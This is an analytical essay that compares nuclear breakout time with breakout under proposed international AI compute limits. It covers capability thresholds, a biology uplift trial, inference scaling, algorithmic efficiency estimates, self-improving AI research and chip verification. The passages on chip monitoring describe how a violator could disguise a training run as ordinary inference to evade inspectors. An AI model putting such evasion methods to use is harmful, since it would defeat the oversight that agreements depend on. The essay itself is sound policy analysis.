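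A prohibition would have stopped Astra once it crossed the threshold. OpenAI instead delayed parts of the model's development and release, added safeguards, and then announced that it would make the model available, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. Developers' thresholds mark the point where more protection is due. Negotiators seeking an AI counterpart to the bomb could not simply copy them, since by OpenAI's own assessment at least one company has already crossed one.

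### Biology thresholds and a trial of novices

Biology is one of the few fields where a precautionary threshold can be compared with an experiment. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Test results influenced their decisions. On a set of difficult virology troubleshooting questions, leading human experts averaged 22 percent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent.

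In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such models help a beginner in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from the same three companies, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

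Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent), so AI appeared not to help. Some other results favored the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks in an analysis they designed afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

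The trial does not show that the companies were wrong to raise the alarm. With only nine completions, it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and its range for the effect includes more than a doubling. Its results also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Part of the failure in 2025 was therefore due to the models rather than to the difficulty of learning laboratory work from text, and that part may already have shrunk.

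The trial does undermine the idea that a benchmark can measure this capability. Models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory. Even a perfect trial would leave the threshold undefined. If AI really does make success 1.4 times as likely, the parties to a treaty would still have to decide whether that "significantly helps" a would-be attacker and, if not, what multiple would. No experiment can settle this, because the answer depends on how much additional risk the parties are willing to accept.

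### A line across a smooth curve

Better tests would reduce uncertainty about how capable a given model is. But AI capability increases gradually, so the tests would still not show which level to treat as dangerous.

Any given bomb design requires a minimum amount of uranium to explode, and a state with half that amount has no working bomb. Designers disagree about the minimum, and a better design lowers it, but the threshold is real, and the significant quantity is a round number set somewhere near it.

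A time horizon of 40 hours has nothing comparable beneath it. A model that can do 39-hour tasks is very slightly less useful to an attacker, or to a secret research project, than one that can do 41-hour tasks. ARC Prize's results show the same gradation within a single model. Under the standard harness, Astra's score climbs from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high and 62.7 at the maximum. One could draw a line at 50 percent, but only because 50 is a round number. (What a violator gains at each point along such a curve is a separate matter.)

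The best candidate for a real boundary is AI that can do AI research without people, since it might improve itself faster than anyone could respond. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, counts such systems as catastrophically dangerous even if they could do no direct harm. But the paper also holds that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system is capable enough to start improving itself this way, and governments may learn where the threshold was only after a system has crossed it.

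AI researchers disagree about whether it is worth drawing red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger a large response from developers or governments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers on this question. One participant noted that software has long contributed to its own improvement, for instance when a compiler optimises code, so "self-improvement" has no obvious starting point. Another said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to mark. The significant quantity avoids this problem because the mass of U-235 it specifies is both concrete and dangerous.

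### Why the dangerous level moves

The 25 kg threshold has not changed since 1977, and neither has the behaviour of U-235. An AI threshold that is correct when an agreement is signed could be wrong a year later, even if nobody trains a new model.

Longer inference is one reason. A model can produce better answers if it spends more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with additional training:

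effective training compute (in powers of ten) = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs about as well as one trained with 10^27, because 24 + 0.7 × 4 is 26.8. The research behind the 0.7 gives a range of 0.5 to 1. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a more modest example, in which repeated sampling and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 training FLOP.

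The violator in the base case could make the same trade. If it uses 100 times as much compute on each task once the model is running, then under the rule it can cut its training compute by a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25. It then needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^26, and its breakout time falls from 4.8 months to about six days.

This is an extreme reading of a rough rule. The method works best where the model can check its own answers, as in mathematics and programming, and helps less elsewhere. Ord notes that many techniques stop improving after a certain amount of extra inference, and that getting past these plateaus takes research, although developers were making quick progress when he wrote. The violator would also need the extra inference every time it used the model, so although it would have a dangerous ability in six days, its 100,000 chips would run far fewer copies.

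Tools have a similar effect, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 show. Skilled bomb designers also need less uranium than beginners, but the NRDC estimates that going from low to high skill reduces the amount needed for a 20-kiloton bomb by a factor of about three. Nobody has established a comparable limit on how much tools and inference can improve an existing model's performance.

A fixed ability can also become less dangerous as defenses improve. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "hardened" systems, and how hard those systems are to break into depends on their defenders. OpenAI reported Astra's two new vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, and it hopes such models will help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. If that works and defenders install the fixes promptly, the attacks that qualified Astra as Critical in 2026 might fail against the browsers of 2028.

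*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the more general point that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk, which also depends on who the attackers are and what they want. Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the AI already available, each release raises the baseline and makes the next model look safer by comparison. The standard could therefore become much looser without anyone deciding to relax it.

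### Compute as a substitute for capability

The proposed agreements therefore limit training compute instead of AI capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. Compute can be measured objectively by counting FLOP, and laws such as the EU's AI Act already use it. *Toward a Global Regime* rejects capability tests as the main threshold because no set of tests can cover every risk an advanced system might pose.

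Nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, as Barnett points out, so a capability test can only confirm that a violation has succeeded. Compute is visible earlier, at least in principle, because a planned training run needs a certain number of chips for a certain number of months. A breakout calculation needs a quantity like this, because one cannot divide "the ability to automate an entry-level researcher" by a number of chips and get a time.

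Compute is a loose proxy for capability, which is itself a loose proxy for danger. *Beyond Training* reviewed the existing legal thresholds and found that all of them apply to training and none to inference. The EU's law, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, regardless of how much computation its users later spend running it.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer uses much less compute by training a model on a stronger one's outputs, and fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose and typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute used in a model's main training run as a good example of a proxy that can mislead, and warns that a model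 trained on particular data could be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general tests. Better methods also lower the compute needed for a given ability every year. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance*, calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail".

Hooker's criticism is fair if the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models. It is less damaging if the threshold only has to identify very large training runs, which a FLOP count does well. Calculating breakout time requires a threshold that does both. The violator's monthly compute may be known, but the calculation also depends on how much compute is enough to produce a dangerous model, and that figure is subject to all the uncertainty about capability.

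In the base case, a tenfold error in either direction has these effects:

| Compute needed for the dangerous model | Breakout time with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | half a month |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (base case) | 4.8 months |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 years |

If the target takes half a month to reach, the violator finishes at about the time when, by Heinonen's estimate for Iran, inspectors would first notice an unconcealed breach. If it takes four years, almost any inspection system would catch the violation. For the same number of chips, the choice of target alone determines whether the agreement is useless or leaves a comfortable margin for detection.

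A tenfold error is a modest assumption, since Ord's example moves the training requirement by a factor of 1,000 and the one in *Beyond Training* moves it by 100. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers limits at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which it places below, at and above the frontier of the time, and gives arguments for and against each. For uranium, the NRDC's lowest estimate for a 20-kiloton bomb cuts the breakout time from seven months to about six weeks, which is uncomfortable, but a negotiator could plan for it. Planning for the shortest figure in the AI table would mean finding and stopping a hidden project within two weeks, and the true minimum could be shorter.

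### Setting the limit low

Supporters of a compute limit can reasonably reply that negotiators do not need to know exactly where the danger begins if they set the limit well below that point. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP on this reasoning, since a limit set too high could be catastrophic. Barnett likewise recommends that governments act early instead of waiting for a clear signal that may come too late.

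A compute threshold works for judging compliance. Inspectors can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP without assessing what the resulting model could do, and a government caught at 10^25 could not defend itself by arguing that its model was harmless. One researcher interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

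A low compute limit leaves a violator further from the dangerous level than a higher limit would, but it does not give other governments a breakout time. The base-case violator needs only seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the limit is useful because a good deal of work should remain after that. How much remains depends on the distance from the limit to the dangerous level, which nobody knows. The other governments therefore cannot tell whether they have two weeks or four years.

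Ord's example is a harder problem because his model is exactly at the 10^24 limit but performs above the base-case target when given enough inference. Barnett answers that inference on that scale may need a large cluster, which the agreement would already be monitoring. That is plausible for the heaviest uses, but a small number of chips might be enough for a few well-chosen tasks if the techniques improve far enough. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

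The low limit would also prevent uses that people would otherwise be free to pursue. Under the draft agreement, they could keep running existing models, which preserves many of the present benefits. But nobody could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which took four to five times the permitted compute and neither of which has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, but they accept this because they believe the alternative risks human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower will see the agreement as a ban on many harmless models. Some of the researchers interviewed by Field, Douglas and Krueger also worried that red lines drawn too early could hold back useful work.

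The limit would probably also have to come down as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests that a panel of experts should review the limits regularly and that regulators should have the power to change them quickly. The IAEA's experience is not encouraging. Its member states have kept the same significant quantities for decades despite criticism, partly because lowering them would make inspections more expensive. Lowering a compute limit would do the same, and it would also prohibit training runs that were previously legal.

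## The rate: the physics of enrichment and the trends of AI progress

For any given target, breakout time depends on how fast the violator approaches it. The September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran agreement argues that every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to produce, so having half a bomb's worth doesn't speed up production of the rest. It argues that in AI, each advance makes the next one come sooner. On this view, the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI takes less time than the fifth before it, which is one reason the proposal asks for a breakout time of two to three years instead of the one year used for Iran.

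### Enrichment also speeds up

Uranium progress is linear when measured in kilograms of finished product. In the standard case, with a 90 percent product and 0.3 percent waste, each kilogram takes 193 SWU, and the last kilogram takes as much as the first. But a state can also make progress by raising the enrichment of its whole stock, and then the early steps take most of the separative work. NRDC's *Technical Realities Confronting Transition to a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* calculates that reactor fuel at 4.5 percent U-235 already represents 71 percent of the work needed for 80 percent uranium, which is good enough for a simple bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. In the standard case, the share is 69 percent.

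Most of the work of enriching uranium is done before the material is close to weapons grade, because enrichment consists of removing U-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 4.5 percent enrichment there are 21, at 20 percent there are four, and at 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of U-235.

The table shows how long Iran's 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges of 2015, at 1 SWU a year each, would need to enrich each stock of uranium to 90 percent. Each stock is just large enough to yield 27.8 kg at that enrichment.

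| Starting stock | Mass of uranium | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 7 months |
| 4.5% | 590 kg | 69% | 2.2 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 5 days |

The same machines, running at the same speed, take almost five months to enrich uranium by the first four percentage points and a little over two months to enrich it by the remaining 85. This is why Iran's 440 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium worried other governments so much. It is enough for about ten significant quantities, and working centrifuges could finish each one within days.

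So progress in enriching uranium accelerates too, if it is measured by enrichment level. Whether AI progress accelerates also depends on the measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and found that the score of the best models rises linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. But when they converted the same scores into METR's time horizons, the horizons grew exponentially, doubling every four or five months. The data give no reason to treat either scale as the right one.

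The proposal is right on a narrower point, that enriched uranium does not help enrich other uranium. A stock of 60 percent material leaves less enrichment to do, but the centrifuges still deliver 9,000 SWU a year. AI models, by contrast, do help people build the next model.

The more important difference for a breakout calculation is that anyone can calculate the whole enrichment curve in advance. It follows from conservation of mass and the definition of separative work, and it is the same for every country, machine and year. Before the 2015 agreement Iran had enriched uranium only to nearly 20 percent, yet outside analysts could calculate the work needed to get from 20 to 90 percent as confidently as the work needed to reach 20. They had to observe only one number, the output of a centrifuge, which they knew to within about a third.

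The AI curve comes from fitting a line to the capability scores of past models and assuming that the line continues. Ho and colleagues tested this on their own data and found that a line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because developers then adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In retrospect, they date the acceleration to April 2024, after which scores rose almost twice as fast.

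They also tested how quickly their method would detect such a bend. On simulated data with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations without one. In the base case, where breakout takes 4.8 months, inspectors relying on this method could lose more than half of that time before learning their estimate was out of date, and they would often raise false alarms.

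### What sets the rate of AI progress

A developer can improve its models by using more compute, using compute more efficiently, or having existing models do some of the research. In an AI breakout calculation, the closest equivalent of separative work is effective compute, the product of compute and efficiency.

Compute is the easiest to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. The violator in the base case gets none of this growth. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from more compute and half from better software. If that is roughly right, a project with a fixed number of chips loses about half of the progress visible from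 outside, before any other handicap.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. If it triples each year, a given level of ability needs a third as much training compute next year as it needs now. The term is a little misleading, because much of the gain may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. But developers moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and later to text written by other models.

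### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The standard historical estimate of algorithmic progress, a threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The study covered 103 transformers (the design behind today's language models) and 127 other models, mostly of older types, from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a statistical model relating a language model's size, training data and date to how well it predicted text. The fit gave a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, equivalent to tripling every year. The invention of the transformer accounted for a factor of seven, about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale.

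The study covered only pre-training, a model's main training run, and left out the post-training that produces reasoning models. It also assumed that all developers were equally good at any given date, which Anson Ho, who co-wrote it, now calls clearly false. Ho says another researcher, Parker Whitfill, showed that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated because of this assumption. The 95 percent range, recalculated on newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold growth a year.

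Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to get a newer figure. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training compute F as

score = k × ln F + b

where k is how much the score rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore did the work of multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

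This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models in three families. The first two families give efficiency gains of four to five times a year, and the third gives twenty. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third but found no good reason to exclude it. They put the overall range at 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean that methods have not improved at all.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates a rate that is more relevant to a violator, namely how quickly the training compute needed to match an ability falls after somebody first reaches it. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the falling compute requirement. The median line has the requirement falling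 by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gives a factor of about 60.

The individual lines range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. A comparison of two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba supports a high figure. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, a rate equivalent to about 40 times a year.

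In the comments on Scher's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 60, with the median still at 16, and Shah withdrew the point. His other objections seem stronger. Newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks or seen the questions, and many of them use less compute in training by using more at inference. Even so, Shah agreed that three times a year is too low for catching up. Their forecasts for the following year were close, at about 13 times for Shah and 20 for Scher, who gave an 80 percent range of 2 to 200.

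In the newest estimate, from February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho reviewed the others and estimated that overall progress, including later training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He added that his answer might change from day to day. Tenfold is a reasonable working figure, but it rests on his judgement of several weak studies, some of them his own.

### Breakout time with improving methods

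To allow for improving methods, let C be the violator's compute per year and let efficiency grow by a factor g each year. At time t, a year's compute is worth C × g^t, measured by the methods of the starting date. Adding this up from the start to time T and setting the total equal to the target E gives

C × (g^T − 1) / ln g = E

For the base-case violator, C is about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. The target here is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the base-case target, because growth makes more difference over a longer period.

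| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base-case assumption | 48 months |
| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 18 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 14 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 12 months |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 11 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 8 months |

The breakout time falls most between no growth and growth of 3 times a year, from four years to 18 months. Raising the growth factor, g, twentyfold to 60 times a year only shortens it to 8 months. An agreement could survive an error in g within this range if its inspectors were quick. It would be in serious trouble if its designers had assumed no growth and planned for four years.

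Growth matters much less when the target is near. With the original target of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an improvement of ten times a year shortens breakout only from 4.8 months to 3.4. With a target of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the same improvement shortens breakout from 40 years with fixed methods to two years. Growth therefore shortens breakout most in the cases where governments seemed to have plenty of time. It also narrows the range of breakout times that results from uncertainty about the target, but only because the long times become shorter.

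The formula shortens the violator's breakout time by letting improved methods take effect in the middle of a training run, while in practice a developer chooses most of its recipe at the start. A violator that must stick to one recipe might do better to delay the run. If methods improve tenfold a year, its best plan would be to do research for eleven and a half months and then train for a little over five, finishing in about 17 months instead of the formula's 12. An enrichment plant, by contrast, gains nothing by standing idle. Delay would also leave inspectors no large training run to detect for the first two-thirds of the breakout.

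### Models that help build their successors

AI models now write much of AI companies' code and run some of their experiments. If each model speeds up work on the next, g rises and the formula overestimates the time. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask whether this feedback is strong enough to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

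They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a version of the score that Ho and colleagues developed. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index and raises a company's research output by x percent. By their estimates, x percent more research effort eventually makes methods about x percent more efficient, and each 1 percent of efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if this adds more than one further point, which requires x to be above about 15.

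To estimate the current value of x, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with its later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain, spread over 16 points, is only about 9 percent a point. They conclude that AI progress has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback is probably getting stronger.

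That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests. The 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year. If efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, and effort has still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent. But if part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs instead of research, the threshold rises again. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

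Feedback can shorten a breakout even if it isn't self-sustaining. A violator with good models will do research faster than one with poor models, so its starting stock affects its rate as well as how far it has left to go. But running models to help with research uses compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A project with 100,000 chips would have to take the chips for such work from training.

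### Why a covert project may be slower

The efficiency estimates come from companies that compete openly and keep expanding their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, rates that a hidden project could not match.

Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate implies that doubling the total research ever done on AI doubles efficiency. If that is right, efficiency can triple every year only if research effort also triples every year. If effort stays at its present level, efficiency rises in a straight line, and after two years it has grown by a factor of 3.2 instead of 9. A project that does only a fraction of the field's research gets only a fraction of that increase.

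Using the target of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and ignoring for the moment the compute that research takes, the results are:

| Research available to the violator | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None | 48 months |
| Its own, at 1/100 of the field's present effort | 47 months |
| Its own, at 1/10 of the field's present effort | 40 months |
| As much as the whole field does now, without further growth | 23 months |
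| Everything the field discovers, with efficiency tripling every year | 18 months |

For a small, isolated project, the original assumption that methods do not improve is nearly correct. The calculation is crude, since a few excellent researchers might achieve more than a typical group of their size, and AI assistants could make up for some of the missing staff. But it shows how much of the trend depends on the size of the field.

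Research also competes with training for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the violator divided its chips that way and still managed to triple its efficiency every year, it would need 41 months, about half a year less than if it did no research and used every chip for training.

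Some improvements may also depend on ever larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at different scales. As Epoch AI reads the results, the transformer is 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that keeps scaling up therefore measures a growing efficiency gain from the same invention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the study estimates that overall pre-training efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

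The base-case project is already large enough to benefit from the transformer, but it would miss the further gain that its competitors get from next year's bigger runs. The evidence for this is thin, because the study's largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and its figures for the frontier extrapolate from that by five powers of ten. Gains from better data may not depend on scale in the same way. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* considers whether AI can advance on a fixed amount of compute and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as a real example.

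DeepSeek is a poor guide to an isolated project, though, because it worked in a field where others were publishing and selling their results. It seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if software improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other models. Knowing that a method works also helps, since a follower can skip the experiments that failed.

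Scher's figures of 16 to 60 times a year measure this kind of catching up, so they apply to a violator only if somebody has already reached the target. They may be right for a state that wants cyber abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra. If the agreement works and nobody has built the dangerous model, the violator has no one to follow for the last part of the work. The lower estimates are then a better starting point, though they still need to be reduced to account for the project's size.

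How far to reduce them depends on how much the violator learns from everyone else. If the rest of the world triples its efficiency every year and every method leaks immediately, the violator has the 18-month breakout in the table even if it does no research of its own. If only half of the yearly gain leaks, on a logarithmic scale, the violator's efficiency grows by a factor of 1.7 a year and breakout takes 25 months. With no leaks, breakout takes nearly four years. An agreement that slows research everywhere, as MIRI's draft and Plan A are meant to, would also lengthen the first two breakout times, because there would be fewer new methods to leak. It would not affect methods that developers had published before it was signed.

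## The inputs: safeguarded uranium and AI chips in ordinary use

Calculating a breakout time requires knowing the violator's inputs. For Iran these are uranium and centrifuges, and in the AI base case they are chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. All of these have ordinary civilian uses, so inspectors need to know what quantities a country has and how it is using them.

### Enrichment level as a mark of purpose

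The proportion of U-235 in uranium gives some evidence of its purpose. Holdren explains that some newer reactor designs work best above the usual 5 percent, but still below 20 percent. At roughly 20 percent, a uranium bomb becomes possible in theory, though it would be impractically heavy. A country holding uranium at 5 percent may be fuelling reactors, but that would not explain a stock at 90 percent.

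Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment level from microscopic samples. In January 2023, samples from Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, contained particles enriched up to 84 percent. The IAEA later verified that Iran had stockpiled uranium enriched to no more than 60 percent (Lincy and Milhollin, *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, 2025).

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so the United States can seek agreements in which its partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. The line is a little less clear than the paper suggests. American submarines run on highly enriched uranium, and Holdren notes that 60 percent enriched uranium can make a powerful bomb without further enrichment if the designers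 accept a heavier weapon or a smaller explosion.

Centrifuges themselves don't show whether they are meant for reactor fuel or weapons. By Holdren's figures, the roughly 2,900 modern machines needed to fuel one large power reactor could instead make enough material for 15 to 30 bombs a year. The size of a programme gives only a hint of its purpose. Before June 2025, Iran's plants could deliver 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, too little for its single power reactor, which needs about 150,000 and gets its fuel from Russia anyway. Holdren thinks Iran most likely had several motives, including the option of a weapon. To tell what a centrifuge hall is for, inspectors mainly have to measure the uranium that comes out of it.

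### Chips that serve any purpose

When the breakout-time calculation is applied to AI, chips take the place of centrifuges, but inspectors have no simple way to measure their output. The same H100 can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon, and it works the same way whether the agreement permits or forbids that model. The trained model may be just as ambiguous. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

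The way an operator uses its chips leaves some traces. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work at a steady high load and constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. The load on chips that serve customers rises and falls with demand, and these chips exchange less data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, in cooperative data centers, software using signs such as power consumption and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise a training run, and its accuracy falls when the operator spreads the run across several providers.

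Reinforcement learning makes training easier to disguise as inference. The model attempts a problem many times, the developer's software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. By a common approximation, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2 FLOP for each weight the model uses, and training on that token takes about 6. If the developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, inference accounts for 20 of every 26 FLOP, or 77 percent. Its share of chip time is usually higher, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does.

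A violator could therefore generate the attempts on chips scattered among those that serve customers, and run only the weight updates on a tightly connected cluster. Inspectors could still look for the updated weights that the violator would have to keep sending to the scattered chips. But most of the work would look like an ordinary AI service.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare dual-use technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how deeply the technology is built into the economy.

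Military uses of uranium enrichment are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian ones, and enrichment is barely integrated into the civilian economy. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), and very few companies enrich uranium. Military and civilian uses of AI chips are hard to tell apart, and the chips are deeply integrated into the economy. Private companies run most of them, for customers in almost every industry. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

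If inspectors examine the use of AI chips closely enough to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, they may also see a company's methods, its customers' data or a military project that the agreement allows. If they look less closely, they may miss a violation. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can learn a good deal about compliance from swabs and weighing scales while learning rather little about anything else.

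In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose getting around this with trusted devices that analyse what chips are doing without showing inspectors the models, data or code. They think governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

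AI Frontiers argues that because AI is general-purpose, governments should regulate it through technical standards and existing bodies, as they do aviation and medicines, instead of building an "IAEA for AI". That may well be the better approach for most uses of AI, but it would not help a government that feared a rival's secret training run. For that government, the problem with AI's generality is that the equipment it worries about is in ordinary commercial use everywhere.

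### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

Material accountancy starts with a state declaring how much uranium it holds. Inspectors weigh and sample the uranium, and the state must then account for every receipt and shipment. Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved anything. If those lapse for too long, the records no longer establish where the material is, which the IAEA calls a loss of continuity of knowledge.

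The IAEA lost some of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme before any bombing. Iran stopped sharing data from its centrifuge factories in February 2021, and in June 2022 it made the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment from them. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, calculates that if Iran secretly built 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than it installed over the next four years, it would have more than 1,300 extra. By May 2025 the IAEA also had to rely on Iran's own account of the uranium still inside the enrichment process.

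The count of stored uranium was still good enough for a useful estimate of breakout time. On 11 June 2025, Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five bombs in about a week. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* also describes breakout time as near zero by then, but notes that inspectors had regular access.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day the IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors have still not seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites later that year, including a research reactor in Tehran, according to Castanet's November report *UN watchdog hasn't been able to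 verify Iran's stockpile*. Since the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant.

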